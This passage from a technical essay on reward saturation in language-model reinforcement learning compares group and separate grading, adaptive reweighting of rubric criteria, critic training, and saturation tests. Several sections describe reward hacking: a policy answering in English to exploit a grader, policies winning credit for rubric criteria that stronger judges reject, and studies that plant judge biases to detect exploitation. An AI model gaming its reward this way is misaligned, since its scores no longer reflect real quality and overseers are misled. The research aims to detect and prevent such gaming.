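Grading outputs side by side can show which is better even when each would get top marks if graded alone. In the translation study by Yang and colleagues, this method sharply reduced the share of top marks given by DeepSeek-R1. The share given by Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 28–64% to 22–40%, but the remaining top marks don't necessarily indicate saturation. Each group contained two to four translations, about 3.4 on average for most test sets, so giving full marks only to the best translation in each group would produce a share of about 29%.

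The bigger change was in the rankings. The researchers paired expert human translations of difficult passages with machine translations. Gemini ranked the human version higher in 51% of pairs when it scored translations separately and in 89% when it saw them together. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 47% and 82%. These tests assume that the human version is always better.

Yang and colleagues then trained a translation policy with different graders, all based on the same 7-billion-parameter model. A separate language model scored the resulting translations out of 100.

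| Grader used in training | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reward training) | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Model that scores translations separately | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Model that compares translations in a group | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The low results for separate grading reflect the reward hacking described earlier, in which the policy answered in English. During training, the group grader's scores rose more slowly than the separate grader's and did not saturate. But a grader that ranks answers within a group tends to spread its scores no matter how good the answers are, so this pattern isn't strong evidence that the policy still had room to improve.

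Group grading compares outputs only with each other, so it doesn't measure how good they are overall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward the best translation in a group even if all of them are bad. They suggest adding an absolute standard, but that would bring back a scale that can saturate.

### Moving weight to criteria with room left

A total score can keep changing after some of its criteria have saturated. Developers can then reduce the weight of those criteria, much as engineers use gain scheduling to adjust a controller's gains as operating conditions change.

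Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, estimate the saturation P of each criterion as its average score in a group of answers, divided by the maximum. The average gives more weight to answers with a high total reward. The new weight is proportional to

original weight · (1 − P + ε)^γ

where ε is a small constant and γ is 2 in their main experiments. Suppose fluency has a P of 0.95 and following the user's instructions has a P of 0.5. If the original weights are equal and ε is negligible, fluency gets 1% of the total weight and following instructions gets 99%.

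Across three models and six benchmarks, the version that started from weights chosen by GPT-4o beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons. The version that started from equal weights lost only one, scoring 59.8 on one benchmark with Qwen3-8B, compared with 60.2 for the best fixed weighting. The better version's average gain ranged from 1.38 to 2.50 points, depending on the model.

The method could weaken a safety criterion that most answers already satisfy. Suppose seven of eight answers score 10 for avoiding dangerous advice and one scores 0. If all answers count equally in the average, P is 0.875. The safety criterion then has one sixteenth the weight of a criterion that had the same original weight and has a P of 0.5. The dangerous answer could make up for its 10-point loss by scoring 0.625 points higher on that other criterion. Gain scheduling normally compensates for a known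 change in the plant or sensor, but here a high score doesn't show whether the criterion has become unimportant.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across a batch divided by the mean. The table follows one of the paper's examples, in which one reward is nearly saturated and varies only through noise, while the policy has just begun to earn the other.

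| Answer | Saturated reward | New reward | Advantage with equal weights | Advantage with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | +1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, noise cancels the first answer's progress and makes the second answer look best. The new reward has a coefficient of variation of about 1.73, compared with about 0.02 for the other reward, so SAW gives the new reward nearly 99% of the weight.

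The measured gains were small. On a test of how well models call software tools, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% with a 3-billion-parameter one. In a training run with GRPO alone, the reward for correct calls stopped rising after about 30 steps. The low accuracy on the separate test suggests that a reward can vary little even when the model hasn't mastered the task.

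### Training a critic along with the policy

Adaptive controllers update their own settings as the system they control changes. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a critic. Their critic is a language model that writes advice on the policy's attempts, whereas PPO's critic predicts scores. When they froze the critic, its advice became less useful as the policy improved and began to make different mistakes, so they trained the critic and the policy together.

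The policy makes an attempt with score s₀, the critic writes several pieces of advice, and the policy tries again with each. To reward advice that improves an already good attempt, they weight each small gain at score s by

1/(1 − s + η)

where η is a small positive constant. Adding up these weighted gains from s₀ to the new score s₁ gives the critic's reward:

ln[(1 − s₀ + η)/(1 − s₁ + η)]

With η = 0.05, an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, and one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.41. Improving in two steps earns the same total as improving in one step between the same endpoints, and a decline loses as much as the matching improvement earns.

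This weight approximately reverses a sigmoid's compression. Near the top, the sigmoid's slope s(1 − s) is close to 1 − s, so dividing by 1 − s restores the spacing between raw scores. Without η, raising the raw score from 3 to 4 adds 0.97 to the reward, and raising it from 6 to 7 adds 1.00. The weight can't recover a difference that a hard limit has erased, because equal scores still give equal rewards.

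GRPO may cancel part of the effect. All the advice in a group concerns the same attempt, so s₀ is constant and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Dividing by the spread removes most of the extra emphasis on high scores. If half of the advice raises the score by 0.05 and half leaves it unchanged, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the attempt started at 0.10 or 0.90. When the advice produces three or more different results, the weight still changes their relative spacing.

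On four sets of agent tasks, including web shopping and simulated housework, Qwen3-4B averaged 77.9 with the complete system and 70.6 with GRPO. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight. The scores came from an external reward model that didn't learn with the policy, so the system improves the critic's advice but not the reward model. If the reward model saturates or overrates an exploit, the critic learns to give advice that leads the policy to outputs with saturated scores or to the exploit.

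### A higher gain also magnifies errors

All these remedies make small differences near the limit count for more, and some of those differences are grading errors. With η = 0.05, Li and colleagues' weight is about 14 at a score of 0.98 and 1.8 at 0.5. A random error of 0.01 therefore changes the critic's reward by about 0.14 near the top and 0.02 in the middle. Real differences grow by the same factor, so the weight makes a score count for more relative to others without making it more reliable. SAW has the same weakness. If the 0.04 reward in its example were a grading error, that error would get nearly all the weight.

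Dynamic sampling magnifies errors too. Suppose a policy always solves 90% of its problems and gets mixed results on the rest, while the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers at random. In groups of 16, about 15% of the always-solved problems then seem to have mixed results. They make up 57% of the groups that dynamic sampling keeps. In a full batch of 512, about 293 groups would train the policy only on the checker's mistakes, compared with about 68 without dynamic sampling. The number of useful groups would also rise, from 51 to 219.

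An optimizer can also exploit the new range. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the rubric criteria that a policy newly gained credit for in each 25-step interval. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of those criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Some increase might occur without exploitation, because the criteria that are easiest to satisfy honestly run out first. But with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share showed no such trend and stayed between 15% and 28%.

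Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left them to infer the required content, or was merely on the right topic.

Even the stronger grader didn't solve the whole problem, because judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many rubric criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, as both additions in the blood-clot example do. Adding more criteria like these could separate today's best answers but then teach the policy to write long lists.

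### A test with known differences

An easy way to test for saturation is to repeat Han and colleagues' planted-fault comparison at intervals during training. The training grader scores a good answer and a flawed copy of it separately.

The grader can rank each pair correctly, tie it or reverse it, and the developer should record the share of each result. Ties at the maximum score indicate saturation, ties lower on the scale suggest coarse marking, and reversals indicate errors that a longer scale wouldn't fix. Testing faults of several sizes, from one wrong digit to a false conclusion, helps show how large a flaw must be before the grader reliably deducts marks.

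The pairs should come from the current policy's top-scoring answers, because a frozen grader will give nearly the same results on a fixed set of pairs throughout training, even as the policy's scores move into a part of the scale where its answers all tie. With 200 fresh pairs at each check, a rise in the tie rate from 10% to 20% would be about 2.8 standard errors. Each check takes 400 gradings, while a training step with 512 prompts and 16 answers each takes 8,192, so checking every 20 steps would add about 0.25% to the grading.

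The test covers only the faults that someone thought to plant, and a policy may find others. A second judge can catch some of the faults that the test misses. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and counts the criteria that only the training judge accepts. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and the count misses faults that both judges overlook.

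Researchers can also check whether such warnings arrive in time. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge a known bias and train a policy against that judge. Because they know the bias, they can identify when the policy begins to exploit it and compare that point with the first alarm.
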